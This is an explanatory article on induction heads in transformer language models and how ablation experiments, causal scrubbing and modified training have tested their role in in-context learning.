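# Induction-head knock-outs and in-context learning in transformers

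## What induction heads are and how in-context learning is measured

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve its predictions using the text it has already read, with no change to its weights. A model that has seen a few English words paired with their French translations will often translate the next one, and a model halfway through a novel predicts the characters' names far better than it did on the first page. Induction heads are small components of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning. The researchers supported this in small models by removing the heads and measuring how much in-context learning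 declined.

Safety researchers cared about in-context learning because it lets a model's behaviour change at run time, after training and testing are over. Some also feared that it came from a hidden learned optimiser, meaning a trained network that itself runs an optimization algorithm and may not share the safety properties of the process that trained it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls such a network a "mesa-optimizer".

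### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. After each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Reducing the loss by 0.4 nats means multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 1.5.

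A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which named induction heads, describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier ones wrote.

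Only attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets. The head then takes information from the positions it attends to and adds it to the current one. It uses separate weights to compute where to read from and what information to move, and an induction head needs both computations to work correctly.

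A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer applies a non-linear function to each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLP layers, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding those layers. In these attention-only models, the logits are, up to a rescaling, a sum of one contribution from each head and one from the current token. This is no longer true when a model has MLP layers, which is why evidence from attention-only models is much easier to interpret than evidence from ordinary ones.

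### The circuit, step by step

Suppose a model is processing the first Harry Potter novel. "Mr Dursley" has already appeared, and the model has just reached another "Mr". The name "Dursley" is rare, so it is split into several tokens, and the next token to predict is "D".

Two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. At the first mention, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from "D" to the token before it and writes a label into the residual stream at "D" recording that the preceding token was "Mr". It does the same at every position, whatever the text. The induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys from these labels. At the second "Mr", its query matches positions labelled "Mr", so it attends to "D" rather than to the first "Mr". It then copies the token at that position by raising its logit, which makes "D" a more likely continuation. Once "D" is in the text,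 the same two heads promote the next fragment of the name, and if a whole paragraph repeats, they can continue to the end of it.

If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. The circuit can also make predictions worse. In the novel's opening paragraph, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that their models got worse at predicting "Potter" there as induction heads formed during training, because the models now put probability on "D", the start of "Dursley".

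An induction head applies the rule "A was followed by B, here is A again, so expect B" to any tokens, including pairs that may never have occurred in training, rather than storing specific pairs such as "Mr" and "Dursley". Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this description on two-layer attention-only models in a comment published with the 2022 paper. Scherlis replaced each head's real attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on the last two tokens raised this to about 75%, which left roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a very small model.

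Other models produce the same behaviour with a different circuit. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends to the token one place later.

### Why one layer is not enough

A standard one-layer model cannot label "D" with the "Mr" before it. Its heads compare the current token with each earlier token, but the key at "D" contains only "D" and its position. A head in an earlier layer has to add the information about "Mr" first.

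According to Elhage and colleagues, one-layer attention-only models instead learn many "skip-trigrams", fixed associations of the form "A appeared earlier, B is the current token, so C is more likely to come next". These allow some crude copying, but only where general statistics make the copied token plausible. They also produce odd errors. For example, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

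Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved the limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. For a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of dimension m and p bits of numerical precision to solve the task on inputs of length n, the product h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads, a constant dimension, and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

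In the proof, Alice holds k bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. They build one sequence out of Alice's bits and Bob's markers, with a question mark just before the bit Bob wants and another at the end, so that the correct final output is the bit Bob wants. A single attention layer takes weighted averages over the tokens, and the part of each average that comes from Alice's tokens does not depend on Bob's. Alice can therefore send Bob a rounded summary for each head, on the order of h·m·p bits in total, and Bob can finish the calculation alone. Alice must send at least k bits for Bob to be able to recover any bit he chooses, so h·m·p cannot be much smaller than k. The proof holds even if any function is applied at each position after the attention step, so adding an MLP layer on top does not help.

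This is a limit on size, so a large enough single layer could still handle short inputs. It also applies only to the standard design. Olsson and colleagues built a "smeared key" variant that mixes each position's key with the previous position's key, which gives a single layer the information it lacks. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two ordinary layers can do more than the basic task requires, because they can represent induction heads that match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

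### Deciding which heads count

Identifying a circuit from the weights is feasible in a two-layer attention-only model but very hard in a large model with MLP layers, so the 2022 paper defined induction heads by their behavior. A head qualifies if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens rules out a simpler explanation, such as a head attending to "Dursley" in ordinary text merely because surnames often follow "Mr".

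To score prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged the share of attention that the head gave to the positions where induction says it should go. Later papers use two copies. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the score for a sequence of s random tokens followed by its own repetition as

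prefix-matching score = (1 / (s − 1)) × Σ A(s + i, i + 1), summed over i from 1 to s − 1,

where A(s + i, i + 1) is the attention that the i-th token of the second copy pays to the token after its twin in the first. A score of 1 means that all the attention goes to the right place.

The copying score uses 25 random tokens without repetition. The calculation subtracts the mean from the head's direct effect on the logits, discards negative values, and finds the fraction of the remaining increase that falls on the attended token. This fraction is rescaled to run from −1, for a head that raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, for a head that raises only the attended token's logit.

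Heads vary in both their prefix-matching and copying scores. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011, so the clearest induction heads are easy to identify. For heads with lower scores, the classification depends on the chosen cutoff. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues counted a head as an induction head when it scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. In their larger models, they also found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they find, so these don't count as induction heads.

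Later researchers have set very different cutoffs. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head that scores above 0.3. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take the top 2% of heads in each model, whatever their scores. In a one-billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained, 12 of the 128 heads passed 0.8 at some point in training, while a 2% rule would keep two or three. An experiment that removes "the induction heads" may therefore remove a handful or a dozen, and may leave strong ones in place.

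### Two meanings of in-context learning

The 2022 paper measured in-context learning by how loss falls along a text. Later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more to go on, and the paper boiled this down to the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over 10,000 examples of 512 tokens each. With that sign, a more negative number means more in-context learning, though the same paper elsewhere describes the subtraction the other way round. Yin and Steinhardt reversed it and renamed it "token-loss difference", to keep it apart from few-shot performance. In the reversed form,

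in-context learning score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500,

and higher means more gain from context. A score of 0.4 nats, about what the 2022 models with two or more layers reached, means that the typical probability of the right token was about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

Olsson and colleagues said they chose the two positions "somewhat arbitrarily". By token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear, and token 500 is near the end of the excerpt. When they tried other positions, the score still varied only slightly among their large models. A bigger weakness is that the score combines everything that improves prediction between the two positions, from repeated names to more context about the topic, and leaves out any improvement within the first 50 tokens.

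Repetition probably accounts for much of the in-context learning score. In the training text that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context window, so an induction head could in principle have predicted them by copying. Under standard training, the score jumps abruptly early on. The jump disappeared when they recomputed the score using only examples in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th.

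The other meaning, learning a task from examples in the prompt, is more common and has been in public discussion longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, typically gave the model 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in its prompt and tested it on a new case without updating any weights. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new cases the model gets right. Yin and Steinhardt used ten example pairs per prompt and 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. The 2022 researchers knew of both meanings and used falling loss because it did not depend on a particular choice of tasks. They expected the two measures to go together on average, but the definitions don't guarantee this, and a head could matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for the other.

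Few-shot tasks come in two kinds, which Şahin and colleagues call extractive and abstractive. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt. Their example asks for the first word of a list, so the answer to "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" is "pen". In an abstractive task, the model has to produce something the prompt does not contain, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Literal induction cannot produce "Cairo" because "Egypt" has no earlier occurrence to match, and a head that matched on the colon would promote "Athens" or "Beijing", which have the right form but are wrong.

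The model may produce "Cairo" through a looser kind of induction that matches and copies meanings instead of tokens, as Olsson and colleagues suggested for large models. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) points instead to a small set of heads that seem to carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) lists further accounts, including that the model infers a hidden task or carries out something like a learning update as it processes the prompt. It also tests models on prompts where copying a similar example and applying the demonstrated rule give different answers.

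Separating the two kinds of task takes care because many supposedly abstractive tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one may appear among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues measured this effect on 34 such tasks, with five examples per prompt. Their conventionally trained model averaged 20.6% accuracy, but 15.1% when they used only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. On the three tasks that involve whole sentences, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

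## The 2022 knock-out experiment in small models

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning by removing attention heads from trained models, one at a time, and measuring how the in-context learning score changed. They compared this to a knock-out experiment in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. For the models it covered, they considered this by far the strongest of their six lines of evidence.

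### The design

The experiment used twelve models with one to six layers, six of them attention-only and six with MLP layers as well. Every layer had 12 heads, so the smallest models had 12 heads and the largest had 72. The researchers trained each model on about 10 billion tokens and saved a snapshot every 50 steps, 200 in all. The snapshots let them track how the effect of removing a head changed, starting before it became an induction head and continuing to the end of training. With only one training run per model, they could not tell which details of a model were accidents of that run.

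For each removal, the researchers ran the altered model on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and recorded the loss. The twelve models have 504 heads in total, so removing every head at every snapshot would take 100,800 removals. The researchers report more than 50,000. They didn't do the same with larger models because it would have taken too much computing time. The time for each removal is proportional to the model's size, and larger models have more heads to remove.

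Besides the change in the score, they measured whether removing a head undid what the model had learned during the phase change, the short window early in training in which induction heads form. They took one token from each of the 10,000 texts and listed how much the loss on it changed over that window, then made a second list of how much the loss on the same token changed when they removed a head. The dot product of the two lists was negative for induction heads, which indicates that removing them moved the model's predictions back towards what they were before the phase change.

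### Freezing the attention patterns

To remove a head, the researchers replaced its output with zeros. That leaves open what the later heads should do. In a full ablation, the model recomputes everything that comes after the missing head, including where later heads attend. The published plots instead use a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which takes two passes:

1. Run the intact model, save the attention pattern of every head, and discard the predictions.
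2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, forcing all heads to use the saved patterns.

In the second pass, later heads may receive different information from the positions they attend to, but they cannot attend to other positions. Olsson and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full-ablation results, but its text contains none.

Freezing the patterns lets the experiment measure the contribution of the head that delivers the answer, but hides the contribution of previous-token heads. In the "Mr Dursley" example, the induction head uses the previous-token head's label on "D" only to determine where to attend. If the pattern is frozen, the induction head keeps attending to "D" even without the label. A previous-token head can therefore look dispensable in this experiment, although Elhage and colleagues described the induction heads in their two-layer model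 as "totally reliant" on one.

In attention-only models, the choice of method should make no difference when induction heads are knocked out, because these heads form in the last layer and there are no later heads whose attention could change. This is an inference from the architecture; Olsson and colleagues did not report such a comparison. The inference does not extend to all the models with MLP layers. In the five- and six-layer versions, induction heads form more in the second-to-last layer, so freezing the attention patterns could prevent a head in the last layer from compensating for a missing one.

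### The result

Olsson and colleagues concluded that "almost all" in-context learning in the small attention-only models appears to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. They based this on plots with one line per head, showing how much removing that head changed the in-context learning score at each training snapshot. Removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, while removing most other heads appeared to increase it.

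"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not give a percentage for how much in-context learning comes from induction heads. The researchers never removed all of a model's induction heads together, so they did not directly observe a model losing almost all of its in-context learning. They inferred this from many single removals, and the inference depends on whether the effects of those removals can be added up.

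### Why the effects might add up

In an attention-only model, the logits at each position have the form

logits = s × (direct path + sum of the heads' contributions),

where s is a scaling factor from LayerNorm, an operation that keeps the vectors in the residual stream at a standard size. The direct path runs from the current token straight to the output without passing through any head. It can capture the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it has no access to earlier tokens. Everything the model gains from context must therefore come through its heads. When the attention patterns are frozen, each contribution is also linear, so removing a head amounts to subtracting every term that involves it.

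A six-layer attention-only model has 72 heads and no other component that can use the context, so the experiment can test every possible source of in-context learning. If removing induction heads lowers the score and removing the other heads does not, in-context learning must come from the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also had a supporting argument for two-layer models. The only other serious candidates they could see were simple copying heads, but one-layer models have those too and never gain much from context.

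Even the logits do not divide perfectly among heads. In a model with several layers, one head can move information to a position, and a later head can move it from there to another. Removing either head removes this joint contribution, so adding the effects of the two removals counts it twice. Elhage and colleagues measured such contributions in a two-layer model by running it repeatedly with frozen attention patterns, each time substituting the head outputs saved from the previous run. The contributions had little effect on the loss, though the researchers suspected they would matter more in larger models.

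### Where the addition fails

The in-context learning score is a difference between losses, and losses do not add up in the way logits do. The loss on a token is

loss = log(sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary) − logit of the correct token.

The logarithm makes the effect of one head depend on what the other heads have already contributed.

Another problem is that the score is a difference between two losses, so it can rise even when the model gets worse at both positions. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0 at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, which gives a score of 0.4. If removing a head that helps with grammar raises the losses to 4.5 and 3.9, the score rises to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues gave this kind of explanation for why removing most non-induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. Some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of the language and from the context.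 If removing a head weakens the model's knowledge of the language, the model can still predict these tokens from the context, and it has more context to use at token 500.

If ordinary heads are counted as lowering the score, the positive effects of induction heads can add up to more than the whole score. "Almost all" therefore can't mean a share of a fixed total, as it would if each head contributed a separate part of the score.

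Redundancy creates the opposite problem by making important heads look unimportant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two induction heads attend to the same earlier token and each adds 4 to the correct token's logit. With both heads removed, the model gives that token a probability of 11.9%.

| Heads still working | Probability of the correct token | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.8% | 0.002 |
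| One | 88.1% | 0.13 |
| Neither | 11.9% | 2.13 |

Removing either head alone raises the loss by about 0.12 nats, but removing both raises it by 2.12. The two single-removal effects add up to less than an eighth of the joint effect. Here the heads' contributions to the logits add exactly and LayerNorm has no effect, so the whole discrepancy comes from the loss formula.

LayerNorm can also hide a head's importance. It divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's spread, so if removing a head reduces the spread, LayerNorm scales up everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) documents this in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, where only LayerNorm could compensate for a removed head. Zeroing a head there could increase the correct token's lead over a rival, even when the head had been directly helping the correct token.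 The induction heads in the 2022 attention-only models are also in the last layer, so removing them could have the same effect.

Real models develop several induction heads with overlapping roles. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), many heads became strong induction heads, and the researchers learned more by switching off all but one of the second-layer heads than by removing heads one at a time. Task performance then tracked how strongly the remaining head behaved like an induction head. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing a single induction head barely affected a language model's ability to detect a pattern, but removing more than three effectively disabled that ability. Heads that look redundant may also differ. According to *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*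 (2024), GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in the same layer, one of which specialises in cases where at least two preceding tokens match, while the other mainly handles shorter matches.

If induction heads back one another up, the 2022 result underestimates their combined effect, which would strengthen the claim. But other heads could also back one another up, and removing them one at a time would miss their importance too. One could test this by removing all the induction heads at once and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of other heads. Later researchers removed induction heads jointly in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the top five eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain under study, depending on the model.

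### The complication of MLP layers

The results for the six small models with MLP layers looked essentially the same as those for the attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues took them as clear proof that induction heads increase in-context learning in these models too. They were less sure that the heads account for most of it and called the ablations "only suggestive" on that point.

They were cautious because the effects of individual heads don't simply add up in a model with MLP layers. An MLP layer applies a non-linear function to the combined output of several heads, so some in-context learning may come from the combination rather than from any single head. Removing a head can therefore give misleading results in two ways.

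Setting a head's output to zero can exaggerate the head's importance. Suppose a neuron in an MLP layer activates only when its input passes a threshold, and a head adds a roughly constant amount to that input. Zeroing the head's output shifts the neuron's effective threshold and may stop the neuron from working, even if the head carried no useful information about the context. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the head's output with its average instead of zeros, as in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*.

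Removing a head can also understate its importance. If an MLP layer normally draws on two heads but works reasonably well with either one, each looks dispensable when removed alone. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found related compensation between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another partly made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. They also found that late MLP layers push down the model's most likely token. If a removed head had been promoting that token, the MLP layers might push it down less, which would hide part of the damage. MLP layers can still respond when attention patterns are frozen, because freezing only stops later heads from changing where they attend.

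Olsson and colleagues could not explain two results from the models with MLP layers. In the four-layer model, the effects of removing heads were much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model. In the six-layer model, one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from the rest, so removing it appeared to improve in-context learning.

The six-layer attention-only model developed an unusual head in the second half of training. It was not an induction head, but removing it changed the model's predictions in much the same way as reversing the phase change. Since the case for attention-only models depends on ruling out the other heads, this exception should have been examined more closely.

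### Testing the copying account

A knock-out can show that a head matters without showing how it helps. A head might copy perfectly on repeated random tokens and still do something else on ordinary text. Scherlis's checks at Redwood Research address this gap by idealising a head's attention pattern instead of deleting the head. They left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained. The two-layer models in those checks often had only one head of each kind, so redundancy among induction heads was less of a concern. The induction heads also did some fuzzy copying, promoting words similar in meaning to the one they attended to.

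Redwood researchers then tested the account more strictly with a method called causal scrubbing. They specify which inputs each part of a model supposedly depends on, replace all its other inputs with ones from an unrelated text, and measure how much of the performance remains. They studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads, and evaluated its predictions only after tokens where copying tends to help. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and they scored each version of the account by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

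In the simple account, the induction head's query depends only on the current token, its keys depend only on what the previous-token head reports about the preceding token, and the information it copies depends only on the token it attends to. Imposed separately, these restrictions recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference. Imposed together, they recovered just 35%. The researchers then relaxed the account step by step:

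| What the induction heads may use | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| The simple account | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens when deciding where to attend | 76% |
| Also a correction for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 86% |
| Also some exceptions in the previous-token head's behaviour | 89% |

The induction heads still matter, since scrambling their input clearly hurt the model. But these results count against treating a large ablation effect as proof that the textbook circuit alone produced it. The textbook account's biggest error concerned the query. First-layer heads had already changed the representation of the current token before the induction heads read it, and the induction heads had learned to work with the changed version.

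The previous-token head also didn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the curly apostrophe takes up two tokens, it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". Elhage and colleagues also revised their account of a two-layer model after finding a bug in the code for one of their diagrams. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads relied on an additional head, which attends to the last several tokens instead of only the previous one.

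## What the claim about large models rested on

The knock-out experiment covered only models with up to six layers. Olsson and colleagues also studied "full-scale" models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but removed no heads from them. For each kind of model, they separately graded their evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. Each grade reflects the strongest argument they had for that kind of model.

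| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute a majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The researchers graded the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium", and that grade comes entirely from the timing of events during training. They rated an experiment on the architecture as weak evidence for large models. They offered a few examples of individual heads to show that the claim was plausible, and the resemblance between small and large models as an analogy.

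They left out the knock-outs because of the compute required, which they estimated to be proportional to N^1.33 for a full set of removals, where N is the number of parameters. The head counts they list imply even steeper growth. The 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600 heads and a six-layer model with 42 million parameters has 72, so removing every head once would take nearly 7,000 times as much compute in the larger model. Removing only the induction heads and a comparison group from the finished model would have taken far less.

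### The timing of the phase change

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training. It was below 0.15 nats until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came 1–2% of the way through training. The loss curve also had a small bump at that point. Since the loss averages over every kind of prediction, a visible bump implies a widespread change in the model. One-layer models, which did not form induction heads, had no bump, and context never improved their predictions much.

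Olsson and colleagues estimated that over 75% of the final score developed during this window, and noted that one might naively credit all of that to induction heads. The same pattern appeared in small models trained on books alone. They also found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain it, although the small models' learning rate stopped increasing at 1.5 billion tokens, and their phase change occurred between 1 and 3 billion. Models that shared a dataset were trained on the same text in the same order, so their similar timing is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

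The researchers had several doubts themselves. They had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, taken each time the number of training steps doubled. For the four smallest full-scale models, the snapshots fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was inside the window. Two changes that appear between the same pair of snapshots could have happened up to two billion tokens apart.

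Induction heads and in-context learning might also have a common cause. If the phase change is when a model learns to combine its layers, other mechanisms that also require this could form at the same time as induction heads and produce much of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative explanation for large models, which have more heads available for other mechanisms.

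The score can stay constant while the mechanisms behind it change. The loss at token 50 keeps falling as training continues, and a further reduction of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point, so a model may need new mechanisms to keep the same score. The researchers therefore thought the case for induction heads was stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

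This also weakens their argument from small models to large ones. They asked why, if the mechanism changed with size, none of their measurements showed it. But the in-context learning score would be a poor way to detect a new mechanism in a large model. It is about the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model is much more capable. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score leaves out.

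### Changing when induction heads can form

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form and checked whether in-context learning appeared earlier. Their "smeared key" models blend neighbouring keys according to this formula:

new key at position j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j − 1

Here α is a number that the head learns during training, and the function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. At 1, the head uses ordinary keys. At lower values, the key at "D" in "Mr Dursley" increasingly reflects "Mr", so the head no longer needs a previous-token head.

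If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models with smeared keys might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model with smeared keys did go through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model.

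Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, that knocking out a head in a finished model can show that the model needs it at that point, but not that the circuit's formation gave the model the ability in the first place. The smeared-key experiment, they note, intervenes on that formation. It also counts against the idea that in-context learning requires a general ability to combine layers, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine.

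The researchers trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, meaning that a model with little else can achieve the increase. A larger model could have other mechanisms as well, or could replace induction heads later in training. Smeared keys are also not specific to induction heads, because they let every head use information about the preceding token for any purpose.

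### Heads that copy and translate

A head that only repeats exact sequences could hardly account for most of what a large model learns from context. Olsson and colleagues therefore looked for induction heads that also do something more abstract, and described two in their 13-billion-parameter model. One is the head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of only 0.20. When the same sentence appears in English, French and German, this head attends to the word in the earlier versions that comes next in meaning, even if the word order differs. It does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, and the researchers guessed that later layers process its output.

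The other head finds patterns in lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the label depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. When the researchers gave the model these lines, the head directed about 65% of its attention at the colon to the labels of earlier lines in the same category. Both heads also passed the test with repeated random tokens. However, these examples are hand-picked, and the researchers did not remove either head to see whether the model needed it for the task.

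Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly use different heads for copying tokens and for copying meanings. They looked at words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output from just before the model repeated such a word and inserted it into a run where the word had not appeared. Some heads raised the probability of the second fragment, "ax", even though the next token was "w". This suggested that these heads carried the whole word, and the researchers named them concept induction heads.

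In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, removing concept induction heads damaged word-by-word translation but not exact copying. After the heads that copy single tokens were removed, the model could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 of these token-copying heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, another open model.

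Concept induction heads fit the broader suggestion that large models match and copy meanings. But they are evidence against the claim the 2022 examples were meant to support, that the heads that copy random tokens are the ones that match and copy meanings. The two kinds of head may still be related, since some of the concept heads in a third model, OLMo-2-7B, had been good at copying single tokens earlier in training.

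### Training a model not to copy

Şahin and colleagues tested the timing argument by suppressing copying throughout training and checking what the model could still learn. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one in the standard way and the other with a method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX leaves out of the loss the tokens that an induction head could in principle have predicted by copying, which were 31.7% of the total. For example, once "D" has followed "Mr", the loss excludes the prediction of "D" after another "Mr", although the token stays in the model's input.

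HAPAX also discourages copying. At every position that still counts toward the training loss, the correct next token has never followed the current token earlier in the context window, so a literal induction head can only raise the probability of wrong tokens.

At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the standard model's. To test whether training on fewer tokens explained the gap, the researchers trained another model with the same number of positions excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, this model's copying accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the standard model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

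The induction heads were weaker too. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, and that head developed gradually. The standard model had 12 such heads. Of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the standard model. The HAPAX model also did badly on extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt. When asked for the first of five words, it was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the standard model.

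On 34 abstractive tasks, where the model must produce its own answer, the two models performed similarly overall. The last two columns show the results when no example in the prompt has the same answer as the new case.

| Tasks (number) | Standard model | HAPAX | Standard model, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
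| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The advantage of HAPAX in the last two columns probably overstates its ability. Its training made it less likely to predict a token that has already followed the current one, which helps when the answer is kept out of the examples. On sentiment classification, which has few possible answers, keeping the answer out raised its accuracy from 17.4% to 36.8% and lowered the standard model's from 64.6% to 2.7%. The tasks on word forms and meanings are a fairer comparison because their answers rarely appear in the examples anyway. HAPAX was ahead there too, so weakening copying had at least not prevented it from learning such tasks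 from a prompt.

### What happened to the in-context learning score

The in-context learning score followed a very different pattern from few-shot accuracy. It jumped early in the standard model but got worse during training in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other random seeds, which set a model's starting weights. The standard models' scores peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps, or about 3.4 billion tokens, which is within the window reported in 2022. The HAPAX models' scores stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning that these models predicted the 500th token less well than the 50th. This is probably because repeated pairs become more common further into a text, so a model that avoids copying makes more mistakes there.

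The two models did not differ significantly on tokens that copying could not predict, where the standard model's score has no sudden jump. Accuracy on abstractive tasks followed a different timeline. In the additional runs, which kept the answer out of the examples, both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together.

These results support the 2022 account of the in-context learning score in a model much larger than any in the knock-out experiment. When copying was suppressed, the rise in the score disappeared. The results also show that the rise is a poor guide to when a model learns to do abstractive tasks from examples. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that other heads matter more for few-shot accuracy.

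Ordinary models may still use the induction circuit for these tasks, since a model that cannot rely on copying may learn another method. Removing just the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the standard model's accuracy almost to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually. This suggests that the two models solved the tasks differently. It does not prove that the standard model used induction for abstractive tasks, because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the fragments of a word.

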